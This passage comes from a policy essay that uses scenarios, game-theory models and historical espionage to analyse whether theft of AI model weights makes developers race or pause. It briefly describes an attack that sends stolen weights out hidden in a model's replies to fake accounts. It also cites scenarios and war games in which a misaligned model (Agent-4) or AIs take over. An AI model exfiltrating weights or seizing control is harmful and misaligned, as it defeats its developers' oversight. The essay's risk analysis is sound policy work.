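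This argument may be too pessimistic. Under the affordable-pause formula, a two-month lead over a rival moving at half speed allows a pause of about four months, provided the rival doesn't speed up. That is short, but it would be long enough to test a suspect model.

In *AI 2027*, a committee of company and government representatives makes the decision, and the scenario has two endings. In the first, presented as the most plausible, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the second, after a whistleblower has told the public about the danger, it votes 6–4 to slow down. *AI 2027* states that the second ending isn't a recommendation and was written partly to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point.

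In the *AI 2027* slowdown, OpenBrain eventually shuts down Agent-4, brings back older models and trains a more transparent one called Safer-1. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so DeepCent begins to catch up. The President then arranges for OpenBrain to take over most of the computing power of the five trailing American developers, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

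A leader that has lost part of its lead can regain some of it by increasing its computing power or slowing its rival, and then pause. The basic argument leaves out this option. A government can use it far more easily than a company, which couldn't simply take over its competitors' data centres.

A later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, repeats the theft of Agent-2 but gives OpenBrain strong American competitors. OpenBrain is more than six months ahead of China but only about a month ahead of the other American companies. If it paused alone, it would lose its domestic lead within weeks, whether or not China had stolen anything.

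### Why the thief doesn't strike again

*AI 2027* would unfold differently if China kept stealing each new model. A co-author later said that the choice between one theft and repeated thefts had been close to a toss-up. The scenario has only one partly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second theft harder and slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind through 2027, so another theft would have gained it little for the extra effort.

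The next model, Agent-3, is easier to defend because its weights take up about ten terabytes. OpenBrain also closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so a thief would need more than three months to copy the weights out. American intelligence expects to notice preparations for a theft.

A researcher who commented on the story before publication has since become less confident in this defence, because developers were moving towards smaller models with more training by trial and error, and thieves might compress stolen weights more heavily. If they could shrink a model tenfold, a three-month transfer would take about nine days. Compression also speeds up the attack described in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), in which an attacker who has already broken into a server sends the weights out hidden in the model's replies to fake accounts.

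The argument that theft encourages racing depends heavily on whether the thief can steal again. A leader that improves its security after one theft can race ahead and keep its gains, but a leader that doesn't must expect to lose its next model too, so it benefits much less from racing.

### What a pause achieves while the rival carries on

The last part of the argument is that pausing is pointless if the rival keeps working with the stolen model. This is true for some dangers, because a pause doesn't get the weights back or stop anyone from using them for cyberattacks or weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen closed weights pose risks similar to those of openly released ones, possibly without any safeguards. Thieves also lack the legal, commercial and reputational reasons that developers have to deploy a model carefully.

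Neither pausing nor racing recovers stolen models, so the dangers of those models are mostly irrelevant to the choice. The exception is when the developer needs a stronger model to defend against the stolen one, for example by finding and fixing software flaws that the stolen model could exploit. That is a reason to keep going after a theft, though it supports defensive work more than a general race.

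A pause still helps with dangers that only more advanced models would create. The rival can't create those dangers until it has passed the leader, and a pause short enough to keep the leader ahead ends before then. In the earlier example, a leader facing a rival that was short of chips still had 9.4 months for safety work after the theft.

The objection is much stronger once the pause outlasts the lead. The rival is then building the most advanced models, and it may not know or use what the leader learned about safety. The leader can reduce this problem by publishing its safety methods, but it can't make the rival adopt them.

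### The choice as a game between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when stopping the development of superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. It models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each either race or pause. Theft would narrow the gap between them, and the model shows how a narrower gap affects their choices, though it doesn't include theft itself.

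The model has four main variables:

- **Capability gap (Δ).** How far the frontrunner is ahead, taking in computing power, research progress and GDP.
- **Winner's advantage (*W*).** How much worse it is to lose than to win, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- **Cost of lost control (*C*).** How bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for everyone, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If *C* is 2, the disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
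- **Uncertainty (σ).** How unsure everyone is about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. More uncertainty makes the frontrunner's advantage count for less.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that races and wins has an 85% chance of keeping control and a 15% chance of catastrophe, with the 15% based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, and would then do so safely. But pausing lowers its chance of winning if the other side races. A "pause" in the model is therefore closer to slowing down than to stopping.

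The results fall into four kinds, which the paper calls worlds:

- **Safe Harmony.** Both sides pause.
- **Preemption.** Both sides race because each fears being beaten more than it fears catastrophe.
- **Trust.** Each side will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it doesn't.
- **Subversion.** The frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

If *P* is the frontrunner's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, then *P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The frontrunner pauses in response to a pausing rival if

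*C* ≥ *W* × (1 − *P*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) ÷ 0.15 − 1

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ 0.85 × *W* × (1 − *P*) × (e^*B* − 1) ÷ 0.15 − 1

where *B* = 0.15 ÷ σ measures how much speed a state gains by racing. The laggard's conditions are the same, with *P* in place of 1 − *P*.

The calculation below uses one of the paper's settings, a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), and assumes that a theft narrows the gap Δ from 0.3 to 0.1. Both gaps are hypothetical, since the model has no conversion from months of lead to values of Δ.

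| | Before the theft | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both race | 95% | 73% |
| Frontrunner's chance of winning if it pauses and the laggard races | 82% | 38% |
| Frontrunner pauses if the laggard does | at any cost *C* | if *C* is at least 0.4 |
| Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | at any cost *C* | if *C* is at least 4.3 |
| Laggard pauses if the frontrunner does | if *C* is at least 3.9 | if *C* is at least 2.8 |
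| Laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races | if *C* is at least 17.8 | if *C* is at least 13.4 |

Suppose both states think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, so *C* is 2. Before the theft, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races. After the theft, the frontrunner would be more likely to lose than to win if it paused, so both race. The theft moves the states from Subversion to Preemption, consistent with the argument.

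If *C* is 3, the frontrunner again pauses alone before the theft. Afterwards, either both states pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do, so the theft makes a mutual pause possible. If *C* is 5, both pause before and after the theft.

The theft makes a mutual pause possible because it also changes the laggard's incentives. When the frontrunner pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18% before the theft and from 27% to 62% after it. But the laggard causes a catastrophe only if it wins, so the theft also increases the risk of catastrophe it creates by racing, from about 3% to 9%. That risk more than triples, while the increase in its chance of winning from racing grows about 2.6 times.

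Small changes to the assumptions can remove the effect on the frontrunner. With *C* at 2, a theft that narrowed the gap only to 0.2 would leave the frontrunner willing to pause against a racing laggard, because its threshold would be about 1.4. The theft of an old model may narrow the gap only a little, because a stolen checkpoint doesn't affect computing power or GDP, which also count towards the gap, and may barely affect research progress if it is old enough. With more uncertainty (σ = 0.2), both states would pause at a *C* of 2 before and after the theft. If the winner's advantage were 0.7 instead of 1, the theft would turn Subversion into Trust.

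States choose only once in the paper's model. In a longer game, according to the paper, a state would be expected to pause until further safety work is worth less than moving before its rival. A theft would presumably make it end the pause sooner. The model also assumes that the race ends when one side wins, although the loser could still build a dangerous system later. If that risk stayed high whatever the frontrunner did, the frontrunner's pause would be worth less than in the model.

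Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments and the public now see loss of control as a worse outcome than they did in 2023. They point to expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. A leader's estimate of *C* could therefore be rising while thefts narrow its lead. In the example, a rise in *C* from 2 to 5 would outweigh the effect of the theft.

### What players do in war games

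War games put people in the positions that these models describe. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. It turns these into a single story with two endings, and does not report how often players raced or slowed down after a theft.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes a scenario in which China steals the leading American model and stays nearly level, and an arms race follows. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, co-wrote the scenario. The scenario reflects what experienced forecasters find plausible after running many games. It doesn't show that the theft caused the race, because the two countries in the story were already racing before it.

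One player's account of two more recent games run by the same group suggests that factors other than theft may matter more. In the first game, an American government that was unusually worried about AI led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent side, but it couldn't persuade others to support a treaty, partly because the United States had far more computing power. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to negotiate, and the AIs won easily. The player doesn't mention a theft in either game.

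RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about rival American and Chinese "moonshot" programmes to build advanced AI. Players often favoured more capital investment, although no theft took place. If a rival programme alone leads players to spend more, it is hard to tell how much of the spending in a game that includes a theft is due to the theft.

Games have other weaknesses as evidence. The organisers decide how far apart the sides start, whether a theft succeeds and how much it helps the thief, and those choices can largely determine the result. Players also don't risk their jobs, companies or countries. To measure the effect of a theft, someone would have to run the same game many times with and without the theft, using similar players.

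The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there was no public record of a developer deciding whether to pause after such a theft.

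## The case that theft makes racing less worthwhile

The opposite argument is that theft makes winning the race less valuable, because a leader won't stay ahead for long if a rival can steal whatever it builds. Losing is also less bad, because the loser can steal the winner's model instead of spending years facing a rival that alone has the most powerful AI. Both sides then have less reason to race, and a leader that pauses gives up less.

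The argument is strongest for states that want to dominate each other and can keep stealing each other's newest models. It is weaker for a company that builds AI to sell it, and it may not apply after a single theft of an old model.

### What a lead is worth when others can copy it

People usually make this argument in reverse, as a worry about better security. A short post on an online forum points out that protecting model weights might encourage racing, because the winner could keep its lead without the loser catching up through theft. The post's author doesn't claim that this is likely, or that better security does more harm than good. In the online debate about theft described earlier, one participant argued that a company has little reason to rush to develop a technology that its competitors can copy almost at once. He thought it mattered more that theft lets each side learn what the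 other has.

The argument is weaker for older checkpoints, but it still applies. Suppose the rival in the earlier example can repeat its theft whenever it likes, always taking a checkpoint four months behind the leader's best model and needing a month to put it to use. The leader then can't stay more than about five months ahead. It still has a reason to protect that lead, but little reason to race for a ten-month one.

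A single theft followed by better security doesn't limit the lead in this way.

The argument also changes if only one side steals, because theft then weakens only one of each side's two reasons to race. Suppose China can steal American models but the United States can't steal Chinese ones. Winning is then worth less to the United States, but losing is as bad as before. For China, winning is worth as much as before, but losing is less bad.

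The game between two states in the previous section gives a rough idea of how much the prize would have to shrink for the frontrunner to pause. In the example from Roussel and colleagues where losing control was twice as bad as a safe win was good, the theft made the frontrunner race. If the theft also cut the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.56 or less, the frontrunner would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard would then pause too. The theft of one old checkpoint is unlikely to remove almost half of the winner's advantage, but the ability to steal every new model might.

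### Whether theft prevents a decisive advantage

States have the most to gain from racing if the first to build very powerful AI can dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first would be enough. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. They suggest a state might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, for example with AI at capability level 30 when everyone else is at level 15. A rival only one level behind might be able to defend itself.

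They then argue that theft makes such a large lead unlikely. With their current security, AI companies can't stop a determined state from stealing their models. People generally place them at SL2 or SL3 on RAND's security scale, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to SL4 or SL5. Competitors could therefore keep catching up by stealing weights, provided they had the skill to use and improve them.

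This argument applies almost as well to old checkpoints as to new ones. If a state needs a 15-level lead to dominate its rivals, a rival prevents this by stealing a model two levels behind the best one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their conclusion as a game in which two states each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers only rank how good each outcome is for a state.

| Outcome for a state | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage |
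|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supporters of racing assume that a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Each state then does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. If racing alone is worth only 3, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

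But a state never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if the rival holds back, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. The paper's case for holding back depends more on the further claims that racing makes a rival more likely to race and that agreements or deterrence could stop a rival that was already racing.

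Theft is only one of their reasons for lowering the 4 to a 3. They also mention sabotage and military strikes on data centres, and the chance that a state racing towards AGI would lose control of it. They accept that none of this is conclusive, partly because AI might help companies defend themselves against theft.

The table leaves the payoff for holding back alone at 0, so it covers only half of the argument that theft discourages racing. If the loser could steal the winner's model, losing would be less bad, and this payoff would be higher. If it were above 1, holding back would be the better choice against a rival that races and no worse against one that holds back, so a state could hold back without having to trust its rival. For an American leader, this would require the United States to be able to steal Chinese models, whereas most discussion of theft is about China stealing American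 ones.

### Why companies may build anyway

In the same online debate, the participant who imagined a government securing a lab only after a theft replied that developers build for commercial reasons and that the risk of theft does little to discourage them. He also rejected the choice between secure and insecure models, arguing that companies will get very strong security at some point and that what matters is whether they get it before or after a rival steals something important.

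The record so far supports him on commercial motives. American companies responded to Chinese distillation of their models by trying to cut off access, and they kept building new ones. Several of their leaders now favour a slowdown because the technology is dangerous, and none has said that copying made the race pointless.

A foreign thief would probably take few of a developer's customers, because it may be short of chips and many businesses wouldn't buy a stolen model from a foreign state. The theft would hurt sales more if the thief published the weights, since other companies could then sell access to the model. Even then, an old model would compete mainly with the developer's cheaper products.

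Governments care more than companies do about military power and security, which a stolen model affects directly. So if theft does make racing less worthwhile, it should discourage governments more.

### When no company can get ahead

Two economic models published in 2026 examine how competing companies choose their speed. Neither includes theft, but both show what happens when leads become less valuable.

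*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period when AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each lab divides its computing power between research, safety and customers. A lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

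Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole period. In this model, racing labs accept a month's delay only if it lowers that total by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of that figure, 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize, 0.25 from ordinary impatience for profits, and 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds. If a common rule set the pace for all three labs, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points.

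| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Head starts count half as much | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Head starts count for nothing | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Theft would come closest to the second row. In the basic version, a lab a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize. If theft halved every head start, that lab would have only about 1.6 times the rival's odds. Shrinking the prize has almost the same effect. The basic version assumes the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or not. If the two were worth the same, racing labs would again spend about 8% of their computing power on research, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 49%.

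Gan also considers what would happen if every lab immediately published its findings about capabilities. The labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, for two reasons. No lab could get ahead, and each lab would have to consider all the danger it added, because its research would advance every other lab too. The second reason would also apply to theft. A developer that expects rivals to copy its models is in effect building their models as well as its own, so it should treat the danger those models create as a reason not to go faster.

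Theft is a poor substitute for publication, however, because a thief gets an old model after a delay and keeps its own findings private. Gan notes that a delay restores part of the contest by giving the publishing lab a head start, and that private research also restores part of it. Gan also notes that this model of the contest leaves out foreign rivals, yet someone stealing from a leading developer is likely to be a foreign rival with private research of its own.

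The numbers depend heavily on how dangerous AI is assumed to be. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains less of the difference between racing and a common rule, and labs with no contest would still spend about 5% of their computing power on research. Labs that think AI is less dangerous slow down less when leads lose their value.

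### A race without a finish line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that earn profits throughout and never reach a finish line. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). A company's capability is its total progress so far, and the gap *G* is how far the leader is ahead.

A safety threshold is the most capability people can handle safely. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than the companies can go, and nothing they do affects it. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster can strike and permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard is the rate at which such disasters strike. A company that moves along the threshold at speed *g* takes no risk.

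Each company's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Companies also prefer profits now to profits later, at a discount rate *r*. A leader on the threshold can race ahead, which raises its profits but risks disaster, or it can pace itself along the threshold and let its rival catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh look for plans that neither company would want to change on its own. What they find depends on two cutoffs for the hazard:

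- Below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), the companies won't pace together for good.
- Between that and (1 − *g*) × α, two outcomes are possible. Each company will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race.
- Above (1 − *g*) × α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other.

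### What a theft does to the leader's choice

The simplest way to add a theft to this model is to treat it as a sudden fall in *G*. The thief jumps forward to the level of the stolen checkpoint, and the leader's own capability doesn't change. The figures below are the value of each choice, as a multiple of the leader's current profits, for a leader that is exactly on the safety threshold when the theft happens. The hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9.

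If the leader races, its rival races too, and the gap stays the same. The leader's profits rise at a rate of 2 from its own progress and fall at a rate of 1 from its rival's, so they grow at a net rate of 1. The discount rate is 3 and the hazard is 0.9. Racing is therefore worth 1 ÷ (3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.3448, whatever the size of the gap.

If the leader paces at half speed, its profits stay flat while the rival is catching up, because its own progress adds only as much to them as the rival's progress takes away. Flat profits would be worth 1 ÷ 3 if they lasted forever. Once the rival has caught up, both companies pace along the threshold, and their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with no risk of disaster. From then on, pacing is worth 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5), or 0.4.

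The value of pacing lies between these two figures, and it is closer to 0.4 when the rival catches up sooner. Fudenberg and Koh give the formula in a proof:

value of pacing = 1 ÷ *B* + (0.4 − 1 ÷ *B*) × e^(−*B* × *G* ÷ (1 − *g*)), where *B* = *r* + β − *g* × α

Here *B* is 3, so the value is 1/3 + (1/15) × e^(−6*G*).

| | Before the theft (*G* = 0.4) | After the theft (*G* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
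| Racing | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Pacing, and the rival paces once level | 0.339 | 0.370 |
| Pacing, and the rival races on once level | 0.334 | 0.340 |

Before the theft, racing is slightly better for the leader, so it races. After the theft, pacing is better, provided the rival also paces once it draws level. The leader switches when the gap falls below about 0.29. If a leader starts pacing when it is far ahead, it loses a large advantage during the long wait before both companies are pacing. A smaller gap shortens that wait and leaves the leader with less advantage to lose.

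The model doesn't fix how long a unit of time is. If a unit is two years, the leader races when its lead is longer than about seven months and paces when it is shorter. A theft that cut its lead from nine months to five would therefore switch it from racing to pacing. But with that unit, the hazard means a 36% chance of disaster in the first year above the threshold, and the discount rate means that a dollar of profit a year from now is worth only 22 cents today. Few companies are that impatient, so these figures illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of a real threshold.

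The theft immediately cuts the leader's profits by about a quarter, because its rival now has a better model. Even after switching to pacing, the leader can expect to earn about a fifth less in total than it could before the theft. The thief's expected earnings more than double, partly because its model is better and partly because both companies now avoid disaster. So a theft that made everyone safer would also reward the thief and encourage more theft.

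With the other numbers unchanged, a theft that cuts the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 makes the leader switch from racing to pacing only if the hazard is between about 0.70 and 0.95. At a lower hazard the leader races even after the theft, and at a higher one it was already pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if the rival paces once it is level with the leader, a larger gap never makes a racing leader slow down. Because theft narrows the gap, within this range it can only push the leader toward pacing.

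### What the rival does once it is level

The result depends mostly on what the rival does after it catches up. If the leader expects the rival to keep racing, pacing after the theft is worth 0.3396 and racing is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. Fudenberg and Koh get the same two figures in an example that also has a gap of 0.1, but in which the hazard rises as the companies move further above the threshold. Against a rival that keeps racing, the leader races at any gap if the hazard is below 1, so the theft makes no difference.

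A rival that has caught up with the leader has a reason to pace, because its payoff is 0.4 if both pace and only 0.3448 if both race. But it will pace only if it expects the leader to do the same, and it has just spent the whole period racing. It must also be able to see what the leader is doing, since Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when models are hidden.

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether a smaller gap makes competitors more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied a laboratory game in which pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, so a theft that lets a rival catch up might make the rival more careful. But players were also more likely to keep choosing the unsafe option after both had chosen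 it, which suggests that two companies that had been racing might find it hard to stop once they were level. The game did not include theft, and its players weren't running companies or countries.

### Where the model may not fit

The example assumes that the leader is at the safety threshold when the theft happens. Many people who want a slowdown think that AI is already well past what anyone can control. In the model, being past the threshold makes pausing less attractive, because the companies would have to stop completely and bear the risk of disaster while safety caught up. With the numbers above, even two level companies would keep racing if they were more than about 0.06 above the threshold, which is about six weeks of progress if a unit is two years. A leader with a gap to protect would give up on pausing at an even smaller distance above the threshold. A late theft may therefore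 do nothing to slow the race.

The model also assumes that the two companies can move equally fast. Parrack estimates that a Chinese lab with equally good models would do research at about 0.53 of an American lab's speed. If the rival's top speed were 0.53 of the leader's, the leader's lead would grow whenever it raced. Racing would be worth 0.41 and pacing at most 0.40, so the leader would race both before and after the theft. The equal-speed assumption fits two American companies, or a Chinese project with enough pooled chips, better than it fits today's rivalry with China.

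A slow rival makes a pause safer, but in this model it also makes racing more profitable. This is consistent with the earlier calculations, in which a slow rival gave the leader more time to pause, because they measured how long a leader could stop and left out how much it would earn by carrying on.

In the same terms, the commercial reply is that if the rival's models took no business from the leader, β would be 0 and the gap would not affect the leader's calculation. Racing would be worth 0.53 and pacing 0.50 at any gap, so the leader would race whether or not anyone had stolen its old models.

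Theft most clearly makes racing less worthwhile when the rival relies on it entirely. Suppose the rival does no research of its own and always has a copy of a leader's model that is a fixed distance behind the latest one. If the leader slows down, the rival slows down too, and the leader keeps its whole lead. Pacing is then worth 0.4 and racing 0.3448, whatever the gap. The leader would pace whenever the hazard was above 0.5, whereas against an independent rival that never stopped racing, the hazard would have to be above 1. This result depends on the rival being unable to advance alone. Chinese labs do much of their own research, so they fall somewhere between the fully dependent rival and the independent one.

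Only the more capable company's position relative to the threshold creates risk in the model, which therefore leaves out misuse of the stolen copy.

### Why the two games disagree

A smaller gap makes the frontrunner less willing to pause in the game between states described earlier, but more willing in Fudenberg and Koh's game. Two differences between the games explain most of this contrast.

One difference is what the players compete for. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states compete for a single prize. When they are nearly level, a small loss of speed can decide who wins, so slowing down hurts a state's chances most when the race is closest. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a company earns extra profits for as long as it leads, but nobody wins outright. A small lead brings only a little extra profit, so giving it up costs little.

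The two games also differ in how the rival can respond. In Roussel and colleagues' game, states choose once, and a frontrunner that pauses while the laggard races may lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, companies watch each other and can change speed at any time, so a leader can let its rival catch up in the hope that both will then slow down. Without that hope, the leader in the example races, as the frontrunner does in Roussel and colleagues' game.

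The game that better describes a real leader depends on how close the leader thinks a decisive capability is. If a lead of a few months could give one company or country permanent control of events, the contest for a prize fits better, and theft is likely to encourage racing. If AI stays a business in which several companies make money at once, the other game fits better. A leader might reasonably switch views as its models improve, so the theft of an older model early on could have the opposite effect from the same theft a year or two later.

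### What theft did to a thief's own research

Theft may also lead the thief to do less research of its own, an effect neither model includes. The best evidence for this comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in West German companies and universities.

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the Stasi's database to measure how the spying affected productivity, meaning how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that arrived between 1968 and 1989. The researchers used the keywords attached to each piece to sort the information into 16 industries. They then tested whether the productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed more in industries about which the spies had sent more information. An earlier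 working paper with the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the method in detail.

Spies might have concentrated on industries that were going to catch up anyway. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at information from informants who were already active at the start, and at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both tests gave slightly larger effects than the main analysis. The researchers also checked whether the information predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and other rich countries, where East German spying should have had no effect, and found that it did not.

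The spying helped East Germany, though it remained far behind. According to the published study, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain, and the effect was largest in industries that were already close to the West German frontier. The working paper estimates that in electronics, the spies' main target, the productivity gap was 416% in 1989 and would have been 562% without the spying.

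These results suggest that a theft helps most when the thief could almost have done the work itself, as the leading Chinese labs probably could. They also suggest that one very useful item, such as a set of weights, can matter more than thousands of minor documents. East German firms had to turn what they stole into products, which took time. In November 1986 the head of the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and the material arrived in stages during 1988. Someone who steals weights can run the model without manufacturing it.

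The working paper also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. The researchers counted patent applications because they had no consistent figures for research spending. Patents may exaggerate the effect, since a firm using stolen technology has good reasons not to apply for one. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's files, judged the whole effort a failure because the secrecy it required conflicted with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson accept that research suffered but think the programme succeeded overall.

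If a Chinese lab responded in the same way, it would close the remaining gap more slowly after a theft, so the theft would reduce the time the leader could safely pause by less than calculated earlier. But to fully offset the theft, the rival short of chips in the earlier example would have to slow from 0.53 to about 0.29, a drop of more than two-fifths. If the stolen model sped up the thief's research, the leader's safe pause would instead be shorter.

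The East German case also offers some evidence about how theft affects the victim. Glitz and Meyersson found that the spying had no noticeable effect on productivity growth in West German industries. But the two economies sold few goods in competition with each other, and many of the companies didn't know what they had lost. An American developer that knew a Chinese rival had stolen its old model would probably care more.

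## What each side knows after a theft

A developer can respond only to thefts it knows about or suspects. The thief learns something about how far ahead the leader is, which could make the thief more or less anxious to race.

### When the leader is wrong about a theft

In the earlier example, a theft cuts the leader's lead from nine months to five, and the rival makes one month of progress per month. If the leader knows about the theft, it can plan a pause of up to five months, but otherwise it will plan as if it still had nine. If it then pauses for seven months, expecting to keep a two-month lead, the rival will catch up after five months and be two months ahead when the leader resumes.

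An undetected theft doesn't change the leader's incentive to pause, but it makes pausing more dangerous because the leader overestimates how long it can safely stop. The overestimate is larger in calendar time if the rival is short of chips. In that case, the leader thinks it can stop for 17 months, when the safe limit is only 9.4.

A leader that wrongly fears a theft makes the opposite mistake. It still has nine months but plans for five, so it gives up safety work it had time for. A pause of a few weeks, like Anthropic's, is short enough to work despite either mistake.

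Mistakes about theft can also change whether the frontrunner pauses. In the earlier example from Roussel and colleagues' game, where losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, a known theft made the frontrunner race instead of pausing. The table below assumes that the frontrunner acts on the gap it believes exists, while the laggard knows the true gap. The laggard races in every case.

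| Situation | Frontrunner's choice | Frontrunner's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Pauses | 82% | 3% |
| Known theft | Races | 73% | 15% |
| Undetected theft | Pauses | 38% | 9% |
| Wrongly feared theft | Races | 95% | 15% |

After an undetected theft, the frontrunner pauses because it thinks it has an 82% chance of winning, when its actual chance is 38%. Catastrophe becomes about three times as likely as with no theft, because the racing state now usually wins. A known theft is even more dangerous because it makes both sides race. Finding out about the theft therefore helps the frontrunner but raises the risk for everyone else.

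A frontrunner that only suspects a theft could make either of two mistakes: racing when there was no theft, or pausing when there was one. If a safe win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a catastrophe as −2, pausing scores about 0.25 higher than racing if there was no theft, and racing scores about 0.13 higher than pausing if there was one. The frontrunner should therefore keep pausing unless it thinks the chance of a theft is above about two in three.

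Real developers may be more nervous than that. In the example from the online debate about theft, Company X planned for the low end of its estimates. A leader that plans this way will treat a theft it thinks is 20% likely much like a confirmed one.

During the cold war the United States overestimated a rival's progress, though no theft was involved. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. As Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, the Americans learned in 1961 that the Soviets had four, while they themselves had 40. The United States kept building after it discovered the mistake, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

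South Africa is closer to the undetected case. It secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel, but no rival started a race in response, because none knew how far the programme had got.

### What the thief learns

Fear of a rival's hidden model might drive a race that neither side wants. One participant in the online debate about theft argued that a race gets worse when one side fears that its competitor has a decisive model and can't steal it to check. He guessed that the best stable outcome is for major nations to have access to each other's models.

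He compared this to counting nuclear weapons. Suppose two rivals are equally matched, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be terrible, each will invest more to be safe, notice the other doing the same, and invest more again. If both could verify the true numbers, they could stop sooner.

Another participant gave three replies:

- Counting a rival's warheads doesn't give you any warheads, but stealing a model gives you the model.
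- Having more warheads barely helps a country make further warheads, whereas AI can speed up AI research.
- The comparison assumes that rivals' estimates of each other are imprecise but right on average. AI companies probably underestimate how close their competitors are to superintelligence, just as they underestimate how close they are themselves, so an accurate look could alarm them.

The first participant accepted the second reply as an important argument against letting models spread. He was less sure about the third, since people often underreact to a danger and then overreact, as many did with COVID. He also thought computing power would matter more than weights. That would make AI more like nuclear weapons, because a country that has seen its rival's design still has to build the arsenal.

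The other side answered that once a country has several thousand warheads, extra ones are worth almost nothing, however many its rival has. A company holding a powerful stolen model has no comparable point at which it can stop. If it doesn't use the model to make further advances, its opponent might, and might gain a huge advantage.

The nuclear comparison is weaker still for an older checkpoint. The thief learns how good the leader was some months ago, but the leader's current model could be a little better or a great deal better. As Banerjee noted, weights also reveal little about how the developer made the model. A thief that took two checkpoints from different dates could estimate how fast the leader is improving, but a single checkpoint mostly gives it a lower bound on the leader's current capability.

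### Access without theft

A developer could show a rival what its model can do without giving up the weights by keeping the model on its own servers and letting the rival query it through an interface, much as customers do. The rival could test the model but couldn't retrain it, remove its safeguards or run it on its own chips. The developer would have to limit the rival's queries, because the rival could use the answers to train its own model through distillation.

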